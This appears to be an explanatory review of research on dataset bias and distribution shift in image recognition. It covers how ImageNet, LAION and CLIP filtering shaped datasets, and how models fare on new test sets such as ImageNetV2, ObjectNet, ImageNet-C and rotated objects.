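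The two datasets did differ in variety. Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to compare pairs of pictures from the same category, and in almost two thirds of the categories LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. Models did worst in the categories where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet. They missed quite ordinary examples, such as pillows that were not rectangular, a bolete (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan, a thimble among many other items, and statues or paintings of Egyptian cats. They recognised a grille only when it was on a car.

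Some of the failures come from concept shift rather than from the models. In ImageNet, "brass" means a brass memorial, while in LAIONet it covers brass in the wider sense. Shirali and Hardt say that categories with such large drops are few and hardly affect the totals. Accuracy also fell when they changed the method. With a different text model in place of CLIP, it fell by 10 to 15 points. When they kept only the 50 pictures per category whose text fitted best, it fell by 7 to 10 points for models that did well on ImageNet.

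#### Why choosing by caption keeps more variety

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with a simple causal model. A category, such as "chair", gives rise to both a picture and a text. For LAIONet, whether a picture gets in depends only on the text. Once the text is known, learning that the picture was selected adds nothing about what it looks like:

P(picture | text, selected) = P(picture | text)

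For ImageNet, people chose images based partly on the pictures themselves, so the equation no longer holds. If 10% of the pictures captioned "our kitchen chairs" show an overturned chair, choosing by caption leaves that share at 10%, while the stricter vote in the earlier example would cut it to about 4%.

Shirali and Hardt call the text an information bottleneck, because a short caption contains much less information than the picture. The less information about the picture the selection uses, the less it can distort what the selected pictures look like. Selecting by caption can still cause some distortion. For example, if people who photograph overturned chairs tend to write "moving day", a search of captions for "chair" will miss those pictures.

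They supported this account with three further tests:

- **Varying the strictness of the vote.** They compared the three test sets that Recht and colleagues had built, whose average selection frequencies were 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. The set with the lowest frequency was about as varied as LAIONet. As the frequency rose, the pictures became more alike and the sets came to resemble ImageNet.
- **Checking whether the text explains the choice.** Other researchers had recovered the Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. Most of these texts fitted their category well, but a sizeable minority did not, and the worst-fitting ones were on average closer to at least 5% of the other categories. A search by text alone would probably not have picked those pictures for the category they ended up in.
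- **Searching with ImageNet's own captions.** For each recovered text, they found the LAION picture with the most similar text. If text alone had determined the selection, these pictures should have been about as varied as ImageNet's. In almost 70% of the categories they were significantly more varied.

The first test is the most convincing because all three sets came from the same pool of Flickr pictures and the same period, and differed mainly in how strict the vote was. The other two tests depend on how complete the recovered texts are. In the third, many texts also had no close match in LAION. When Shirali and Hardt required closer matches, the new pictures looked more like ImageNet's but could still be told apart. LAION's pictures are also several years newer. Recht and colleagues point out that cars and mobile phones changed a good deal in the decade after ImageNet. Such changes could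 explain some of the extra variety in LAIONet, but not the result of the first test.

### Telling datasets apart

If every collection process leaves its own skew, a classifier should be able to tell which dataset a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and tested it on new images. It named the right dataset 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some datasets show street scenes and others single objects, which makes the task easier. But when Torralba and Efros cropped the images to show only a car, a classifier still picked the right dataset out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

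They also trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. It averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones, but some datasets are also easier than others, which affects the comparison. For example, a classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet itself and 33.9% on the other datasets.

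Datasets have since become thousands of times larger, and their creators have tried to make them more diverse. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with a modern neural network and six large collections. On three of them (Flickr photographs from YFCC, web images with captions from CC, and web images from DataComp), the network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With all six, it was right 69.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. A tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers still reached 72.4% on the first three.

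As a control, Liu and He split a single dataset at random into several fake "datasets". The network could then succeed only by memorising which fake dataset each picture was in, and this soon became impossible as they added pictures. With real datasets, more training pictures made the network better at identifying which dataset new pictures came from, so it was learning something general about each one.

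The results also suggest that the differences come from how the pictures were collected. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from the six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four, at 63% to 72%, are the only ones that include both LAION and DataComp. The makers of both datasets started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered with CLIP.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies that applied this test beyond everyday photographs, to driving scenes, number plates and 15 public collections of brain scans. High accuracy shows that the datasets differ, but it doesn't show how they differ or which one is closer to the world. A network could in principle succeed by detecting how a website compresses its images, which would matter little for recognising chairs. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) therefore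 examines what forms the differences take. There is also no neutral collection to compare the datasets with. Torralba and Efros observe that a sample of the real visual world would be another dataset with its own biases.

### Filtering pictures with CLIP

People cannot look through billions of web pictures, so the makers of LAION and DataComp had CLIP do it. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and a text into another list of the same length, v. Its training pushed the two lists to point in similar directions when the picture and text belong together. The filter measures this with the cosine similarity:

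similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION-400M's makers discarded every pair that scored below 0.3. DataComp's makers ranked the pairs and kept the top 30%. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that this put the cut-off at 0.243 for one version of CLIP and 0.281 for another. The score therefore has no fixed meaning, and whether a pair is kept can depend on which version of CLIP scores it.

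In Shirali and Hardt's terms, this is selection by sight again, with a model in place of the Mechanical Turk workers. Suppose someone posts a picture of an overturned chair with the accurate text "a chair on its side". If CLIP fails to recognise the chair, the score will be low, and the filter will discard a correct pair because an existing model handles the picture badly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the filter tends to reproduce the data CLIP learned from, but they could not check because OpenAI has not released that data.

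Hong and colleagues audited the filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool. They kept the top 30%, as DataComp's makers had, and compared how often different kinds of pair passed:

- **Websites.** Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Stock photographs are professional pictures, usually made to illustrate a subject clearly.
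- **Languages and countries.** About 48% of pairs with English text passed. Other languages did worse, and those that were rare in the pool tended to do worst. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates.
- **People.** Pairs whose text contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than pairs with other identity words. Among pictures with a single face, the pool had 42% more faces that software classified as male than as female. After filtering, the gap was 64%.

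Hong and colleagues call the last pattern exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce lost a larger share of their pictures. The chair example shows the same effect, where overturned chairs fell from 10% to 4%.

Hong and colleagues discuss the audit's limits. Software guessed the age and gender of the people in the pictures, and such software makes more errors for some groups than for others. The differences in pass rates are real effects of the filter, but they need not mean that CLIP reacts to the people themselves, because some groups may appear more often on websites that describe their pictures carefully. The high pass rate of stock photographs fits the idea that the filter prefers clear, typical pictures, but the audit did not measure viewpoint, pose or lighting.

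### Filtering text for language models

Developers of language models filter web text in similar ways, and Hong and colleagues summarise several audits of the results. The simplest filter, a blocklist, removes text that contains certain words. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist used for C4, a widely used collection of web text, was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups. A blocklist removes both an insult and a support group's web page if they contain the same blocked word.

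Other filters try to judge quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text resembling sources it considered good, such as Wikipedia. Gururangan and colleagues found that this kind of filter was more likely to rate school writing as high quality if it came from larger schools or from wealthier and more urban areas. Lucy and colleagues applied a range of language and quality filters to website creators' descriptions of themselves, and found that removal rates varied with topic and region.

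These quality filters compare a text with a model of good writing, whereas annotators voting on an image compare it with a category. A filter can therefore reject a truthful account of a rare event just because it is clumsily written, which removes the event from the training data.

### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web data is mostly unusable as labelled examples. In the chair example, dropping the vote would recover 62 overturned chairs but also let in 9,000 pictures of something else. The text attached to web pictures is also unreliable. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home page images had no alternative text, the description that screen readers use. Of the images that had alternative text, 10.9% had a useless description, such as the word "blank". Many website owners write these descriptions to attract search traffic, regardless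 of what the picture shows.

Deng and colleagues tested whether this cleaning helped. They classified animal pictures by finding the 100 most similar pictures in their collection and counting how many belonged to each category. This worked better with the pictures that workers had approved than with the raw search results. But the test images came from another curated dataset, so the experiment could not show whether cleaning had hurt performance on unusual pictures.

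The evidence for CLIP filtering is similar. DataComp compared many ways of filtering the same pool, and the best of its basic methods included CLIP. Hong and colleagues report that, in work by Nguyen and colleagues, filtering noisy data with CLIP could produce models that cope better with distribution shift. So for unfamiliar inputs, the benefit of removing mismatched pairs may outweigh the harm of losing some unusual pictures. But Fang and colleagues found that a more accurate CLIP does not always make a better filter.

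The right strictness for a filter depends on how its makers measure success. Hong and colleagues point out that the teams behind LAION and DataComp justified their filters by accuracy on selected benchmarks, including ImageNet. ImageNet's pictures were themselves selected by majority vote, so unusual views are scarce there too. A filter could therefore discard most pictures of overturned chairs and barely lower a model's accuracy on such a test.

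To make a dataset more varied, Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing candidates by a short description instead of by the picture. The pictures would still need some checking because captions are often wrong, but the check could perhaps be fairly lenient. In the invented vote, lowering the threshold from seven votes out of ten to five saved 45 of the 100 overturned chairs and let in 15 wrong pictures among about a thousand.

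## What happens when test photographs are collected afresh

A test set held back from the training data has the same gaps, so researchers check for those gaps by taking or gathering new photographs of the same kinds of object. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021. Their scores come from models that are now obsolete, but later work still relies on their methods.

### ImageNetV2

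By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues tested whether models would score as well on new images chosen in the same way. They collected Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals and asked Mechanical Turk workers to select those that fitted each category, using instructions modelled on ImageNet's. They included some original ImageNet pictures in every task so that they could measure the selection frequency of old and new pictures, meaning the share of workers who selected each one, under the same conditions.

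They then chose ten new pictures per category so that the selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. After removing wrongly labelled pictures by hand, they had a test set of 10,000 images, called ImageNetV2.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking barely changed. The model in 21st place stayed there, and so did AlexNet in 64th, while a few models near the top swapped places. A straight line described the results well:

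accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

Sampling error cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another possible explanation was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had repeatedly kept whatever scored well on the same images. If some of those gains were specific to those images, later models, which had benefited from more of this tuning, should have improved little on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.11 extra points on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

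They favoured the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, they built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. One included only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points below the ImageNet score. The other included the ten pictures with the highest selection frequency in each category, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points above the ImageNet score. All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied about as much between them as between the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models designed to match it.

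A new test set can be harder for models without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new photographs, while people's average accuracy hardly changed.

### How noisy votes made the new test harder

Recht and colleagues had matched the selection frequencies of the new and original pictures so that the new ones would not be harder. Engstrom and colleagues found that the matching had failed because ten or so votes per picture measure selection frequency only roughly.

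They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one fair coin in 1,024 lands heads all ten times, so a pile of 10,240 would contain about ten matches. If those ten coins were flipped again, they would land heads about half the time.

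ImageNet's pictures had already passed a vote, whereas the new Flickr candidates had not, and many of them were poor. A candidate that happened to score 0.75 was therefore more likely to be a worse picture that had been lucky. An ImageNet picture with the same score was more likely to be a better one that had been unlucky. In symbols, if s is a picture's true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one, then

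P(s | ŝ) ∝ P(s) × P(ŝ | s)

The second factor is the same for both sources, but P(s), the spread of true frequencies, is not.

Using a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that extra votes correct this only slowly. With n votes per picture and one illustrative choice of P(s), the selected set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + 4) resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The share resembling the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten votes and still 9% with forty.

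Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. On these, ImageNetV2's average selection frequency was 4.5 points below ImageNet's, whereas the original measurements had put it slightly ahead. Because the new votes came from a somewhat different set-up, they also repeated the matching with the original votes, using five per picture instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

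They reweighted the ImageNetV2 pictures to match ImageNet's selection frequencies. With the 40 new votes, this reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so they estimated the remaining bias in two ways. A standard statistical correction brought the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The lowest figure depends on that model's assumptions, but reweighting alone halved the drop without them.

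The correction supports the idea that the new pictures were harder, and leaves much less of the drop in accuracy for overfitting or any other difference to explain. But the models still made errors on those pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both test sets, so the models were losing accuracy on pictures that careful viewers could still name.

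### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 is a mild test by design, since its makers tried to keep everything the same. Barbu and colleagues deliberately varied what photographers usually keep constant. For each picture in ObjectNet, their software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. A worker at home watched a phone animation of a box turning into the required position, then turned the real object the same way and lined it up with an outline of the box on the camera screen. Workers never saw an example picture of the object, because it might have nudged them towards a typical object.

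Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which Barbu and colleagues rejected about 48%. Many workers who lacked an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that they would not remove photographs for being hard to recognise. The final 50,000 photographs show 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

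Barbu and colleagues tested six leading models from 2012 to 2018 on those 113 categories. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. ResNet-152, a widely used network, got 29% right. Seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary test that asked which objects were present. The pictures they missed mostly showed unusual objects or views that hid what the object was. In other respects ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet, because the object is usually near the centre and mostly unobstructed.

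#### What caused the drop

Barbu and colleagues compared accuracy across conditions and found gaps of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels. But they had first sorted the conditions from best to worst separately for each kind of object, which exaggerates the gaps. Each object has about 160 photographs, or about 40 per room. Even if a model were right 30% of the time in every room, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of the four rooms. The differences between conditions are therefore much weaker evidence than the overall drop.

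Retraining on a few ObjectNet images helped less than would be expected if the models' only difficulty were the unfamiliar look of phone snapshots. In earlier work on 11 other datasets, cited by Barbu and colleagues, training on eight images per category raised accuracy by about 37 points. On ObjectNet, eight images raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 images raised it to only 50%. Barbu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, so they were testing how useful its existing features were, and a fully retrained network might have done better.

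Some of the loss came from the objects' surroundings. In Borji's reanalysis of ObjectNet, testing models on the object alone instead of the whole scene improved their performance by around 20–30%. Relative to the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, this recovered around 10–15% of the loss. Cropping also gives the model information it would not normally have, because someone must first find the object. Borji questioned some of ObjectNet's labels too, but found that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

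### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A is a set of pictures chosen to be difficult. According to Taori and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere, ran them through ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, and kept pictures that it got wrong. The pictures are real and unaltered, but this selection guarantees that ResNet-50 will fail on them.

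Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 categories. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The initial drop on ImageNetV2 was much smaller, but later models closed that gap far more slowly.

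Something similar happened with Swag, a text-based test of common-sense reasoning whose questions were also selected to defeat existing models. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. A very low score on such a test may therefore show mainly that the test's makers chose the questions using a model similar to the one being tested.

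### New cameras, homes and photographers

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, are a more natural example of the problem. A fixed camera's pictures all have the same background, so a model can learn that a certain fallen log usually comes with deer. A conservation group that puts up a new camera needs a model that recognises deer without the log. In iWildCam, one of the ten datasets in the WILDS collection, the test pictures come from cameras not used in training. Miller, Taori and colleagues note in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that the cameras differ markedly in angle, lighting and background.

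The differences in WILDS occur naturally, which makes it a good check on methods that excel on artificial shifts. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain even for these methods.

ObjectNet's random instructions control how workers photograph objects, but the objects are still ones the workers own. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels around the world, varies the objects themselves. A stove may be a steel cooker in one home and an open fire in another, so a model that recognises the cooker at every rotation could still fail to recognise the fire. Taori and colleagues point out that ImageNet has little geographical variety, but they did not include a test like Dollar Street.

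VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people, who cannot check the framing or focus on the screen, so the subject may be blurred or half outside the picture. ObjectNet leaves out most pictures like these because its workers had to confirm that each photograph was not too blurry. But an app that describes products to blind users would routinely receive such pictures.

### Effective robustness

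A model can do better on new photographs simply because it is better at recognising objects in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues compare a model's score with the score that its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

Here β is a line fitted to models trained in the standard way. Taori and colleagues fit it on a rescaled axis, but the straight line from ImageNetV2 is close enough for an example with two invented models:

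| | ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Actual on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| Model B | 70% | 57.5% | 62.5% | +5 points |

Model B loses less accuracy than expected, but A is still right more often on the new photographs, so most users would do better with A. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a given model's accuracy on shifted data.

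The two measures can conflict. One test uses short video clips and scores a model by its worst prediction among neighbouring frames, which look nearly the same to a person. On one set of videos, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did better than expected given their accuracy on the standard test. But those built on ResNet-50 scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the same videos than they would have with ordinary training.

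Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that used techniques meant to make them robust. On new test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, these techniques gave little or no effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, the best of which cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. More data did not always help, though, and one model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

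### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller and colleagues tested this on more than 3,000 trained models and a wide range of shifts. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when the models all lie on a line and 0 when the line has no predictive value. R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it.

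This pattern is far more regular than theory requires. Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how far accuracy can fall, but two equally accurate models could still respond to a shift quite differently within that limit.

#### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the classifier is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has

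accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Undoing Φ gives a rescaled accuracy on which 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, the accuracies on two test sets always lie on a straight line.

Suppose a new test set is harder on average but no more varied, so that every classifier loses 0.35 on the rescaled axis:

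| Ordinary accuracy | Rescaled | After the shift | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 56.0% | 13.2 points |
| 84.1% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 74.2% | 9.9 points |
| 97.7% | 2.00 | 1.65 | 95.1% | 2.7 points |

The classifiers keep the same ranking and the best ones lose the least accuracy, much as on the real test sets. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a picture that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, and that assumption fails if models rely on different features.

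Miller and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers that draw a flat boundary between two classes. If the data has many dimensions and a shift moves it in a random direction, that direction will almost certainly be nearly at right angles to the one a given classifier uses, so the shift has little effect on how the classifiers compare. The argument fails if the shift follows a feature that some classifiers use more than others.

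#### Where the line fails

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' results comes from microscope images of breast cancer tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The relation between accuracy on familiar and new data was also weak for some artificial distortions, such as random noise, and for one way of splitting the camera-trap pictures into training and test sets.

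Even in the main camera-trap experiment, models trained only on camera-trap pictures fitted their line poorly (R² of 0.536), while models trained on ImageNet first followed a different line more closely (R² of 0.881). Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have helped models handle unfamiliar camera angles. Training on ImageNet first did not move models off the line for satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

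Even without labels for the new photographs, a developer can sometimes check whether models' accuracy on them is a linear function of accuracy on ordinary ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When agreement on the new photographs is a linear function of agreement on ordinary ones, accuracy tends to follow the same line. The developer can then use the line's slope and intercept to estimate a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on ordinary ones.

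### Are these the right tests?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the regular line may reveal a fault in the tests, rather than showing that a developer can improve accuracy on unfamiliar photographs just by improving ordinary accuracy.

In the invented task with cows and camels, the background rule beat the shape rule on the ordinary test but did far worse after the shift. If relying on shortcuts lowered accuracy on a test set, and models relied on them to different degrees, the results should show some of this reversal. A clean upward line suggests that the shortcuts in the training data still work in the test data, or at least do little harm there. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift would expose reliance on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears when those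 conditions hold. They audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and to avoid averaging results across datasets. The advice makes sense for testing whether a training method removes shortcuts, but it would be a poor rule for choosing every test. A company that wants to know how well its product will recognise customers' snapshots should test it on a fair sample of them, even if the results fall on a perfect line.

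ObjectNet also shows that a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on a new test doesn't prove the new test is free of shortcut problems. Its objects were photographed in random rooms, which weakens the usual link between an object and its background. Yet Taori and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy among standard models. One possible reason is that newer models had become better at both recognising shapes and using backgrounds, so their better shape recognition hid the harm from relying on backgrounds. Salaudeen and colleagues found that in some widely used benchmarks, the linear relationship holds for the whole test set but fails for more than half of it.

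### Where newer models stand

Scores on the original ImageNet have little room left to rise. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) compared models that match pictures with text and were not specially trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP, from 2021, scored 77% on the standard test images and 87% on a cleaner version of the test. Newer models scored 83–85% and 91–93%. A good part of the remaining apparent error on the standard test therefore seems to come from the test itself.

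This also makes effective robustness harder to measure. The original lines described models trained on ImageNet, for which ImageNet's test images were in-distribution. A model trained on billions of web pictures has no such obvious in-distribution test set, and if its training data is private, outsiders can't tell whether it includes ObjectNet's photographs. Barbu and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture, to be removed just before testing, so that anyone searching a training set could spot copies.

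Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to find pictures that are unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. They used models similar to CLIP to search existing pictures for objects that fitted their labels poorly, because the object was either incidental to the scene or unusual in form. People then checked the selection, which yielded about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. The ten VLMs tested did notably worse on these than on questions about ordinary pictures, even though most were about common kinds of object.

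Like ImageNet-A, this selection uses existing models to find pictures that existing models handle badly. However, it uses more than one model to choose the pictures and tests a different type of model on them. This makes a sudden recovery like the one on ImageNet-A less likely, but VLMs often contain components similar to CLIP and may share its weaknesses. A fresh random sample of photographs would better show how often such failures occur.

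*AdaLoop* (2026) reports a gap for late-2026 models on 24 visual puzzle tasks, such as jigsaws and paper folding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the puzzles labelled in-distribution and 80.6% on those labelled out-of-distribution. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The three models rank in the same order on both sets, and the strongest loses the least, as on ImageNetV2. However, the labels describe how the benchmark divides its puzzles, not what the models' private training data contained, and puzzles are a poor substitute for photographs of everyday objects.

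## Distorted images and objects in strange poses, shown to models and people

A new photograph of an overturned chair may also differ from the training images in the chair's design, the lighting and the quality of the camera, so if a model fails on it, it is hard to tell why. Researchers therefore also make images in which only one thing changes. They might render a 3D chair upright and then on its side, or blur a photograph that a model has already classified correctly. If the model's answer changes, the rotation or the blur must have caused it. Researchers can show the same images to people to check whether the object is still recognisable. However, some of these images are unlike anything a model will be given in use.

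### Fooling images and the texture debate

In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues generated patterns that looked like static or abstract designs to people but image classifiers placed in ordinary categories with near-certainty. They used the classifiers' outputs to find these patterns, which therefore have more in common with adversarial examples than with unusual photographs. The experiment still showed that a classifier can be highly confident about an input that doesn't resemble its training data.

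In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used manufactured images to find out which features networks rely on. They combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, and recorded which of the two objects models and people named. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture, while people favoured the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure for such tests:

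shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula excludes every picture in which the model names neither object. Out of 1,000 pictures, a model with 400 shape answers and 100 texture answers has a shape bias of 80%. So does a model with 40 shape answers and 10 texture answers, even though it names neither object in the other 950 pictures.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment had other weaknesses. The supposed texture also included colours and fragments of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture answer an advantage. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

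Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from 800 ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy was left. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%, so the weakness was not inherent in the network's design.

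These figures do not establish how much networks rely on texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Smoothing may have reduced the network's accuracy less than shuffling did partly because it removed a smaller share of the texture than shuffling removed of the shape. The comparison between people and models on the shuffled pictures doesn't have this problem, because both saw the same pictures.

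### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by adding artificial distortions, called corruptions, to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, explain how the benchmark scores a model on each corruption by comparing it with a reference model, originally AlexNet:

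corruption error = model's error rates added up over all strengths / reference model's error rates added up over all strengths

Suppose a model's error rates on five strengths of blur are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 55%, and the reference model's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's corruption error for blur is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of the reference model's, which is 170/350, or about 0.49. Averaging this ratio over all the corruptions gives the model's overall score. Dividing by the reference model's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. But a model can also improve its score by becoming more accurate in general, which effective robustness tries to correct for.

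ImageNet-C became the standard test of robustness to distortion, and scores on it have risen a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision model trained without labels and reports that the model has the best ImageNet-C result among those compared.

### Turning familiar objects round

Rotating an object in three dimensions changes its outline and can hide the parts that identify it, whereas blur and noise mostly leave the outline in place.

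Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as school buses and traffic lights, and rendered them against a plain background. On typical views, the widely used classifier Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues then rotated each object at random about all three axes and moved it around the frame and towards or away from the camera. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these poses, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 97% misclassified. Changing a single angle by 8 to 10 degrees sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

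The 97% is a share of all possible poses, counting a school bus on its roof as much as one on its wheels, and most of those poses rarely occur. By simple geometry, angles drawn at random like this put an object within 30 degrees of upright, both front to back and side to side, in only about 6% of pictures. Most of the correct answers came from poses near the camera, so some of the errors occurred because the object looked small rather than because its angle was strange. The classifier also got real photographs wrong, which Alcorn and colleagues found on the internet and whose poses they reproduced with the 3D models, so the failures were not just a product of the rendering.

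They also report that ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. If ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of all poses, it would share about 97% of Inception-v3's errors by chance, so the 99.4% figure would be only weak evidence that the two networks share a weakness.

#### A wider range of networks

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested 38 networks on 17 objects. Abbas and Deny rotated each object around one axis at a time, kept its size fixed, and compared accuracy within 10 degrees of upright with accuracy at all other angles. Accuracy dropped by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5, and was lowest at 90 degrees. The type of network and the training method made little difference, but networks trained on very large datasets did better. A version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images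 had the smallest drop.

When Abbas and Deny rotated an object within the plane of the picture, the weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, while the best networks did better if the background rotated too, as it would with a tilted camera. Abbas and Deny suggest that familiar background features helped the weaker networks, while the mismatch between object and background hurt the performance of the better ones.

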